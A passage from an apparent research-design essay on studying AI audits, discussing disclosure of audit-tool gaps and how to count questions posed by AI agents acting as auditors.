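A general statement such as "outside auditors can't confirm that the test logs are complete" could be very useful to regulators and customers, who may be relying on audits that can't support the claims people make for them. Companies would learn little from it, because they already know what they withhold. The researchers could publish the question and the verdict but withhold the cases where each tool failed, which would also stop toolmakers from tuning their products to those cases. If a gap would help attackers, the researchers could warn the affected companies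 before publishing, as security researchers often do when they find a software flaw.

Advance warning is useful only if someone can fix the gap. Waiting 90 days achieves nothing if nobody knows how, and warning the company first makes things worse if the company is the one that might exploit the gap. The reply is therefore weak for detailed technical gaps, though it is good for gaps in access. Researchers may have to leave a few of the technical gaps out of the public version and state how many they left out.

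### When AI agents ask the questions

Auditors now use AI agents to ask some of their questions, as in METR's investigation at OpenAI, so a study that observed only the human auditors might miss much of the audit.

Agents' searches are easier to collect than people's because software can log every one. But an agent might run 10,000 searches overnight, and if each counted as an information need, they would far outnumber the human auditors' questions. The researchers could count an agent's question only if the answer might change what a person decides or reports. They should also record whether a person wrote the question, an agent suggested it and a person accepted it, or an agent pursued it alone.

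The tool tests would need to include both people and agents. Liang and colleagues suggest that people may prefer timelines and comparison tables, while agents may do better if they can query a small part of the record at a time. A tool could therefore make a question answerable for an agent but not for a person working alone, or the reverse.

This is a reasonable reply for now, because people still choose what to audit and sign the results. It will get weaker as agents take over more of those decisions. If an agent chooses the questions, judges the answers and writes a report that its supervisor barely reads, asking the supervisor which questions were essential won't reveal much about the audit.
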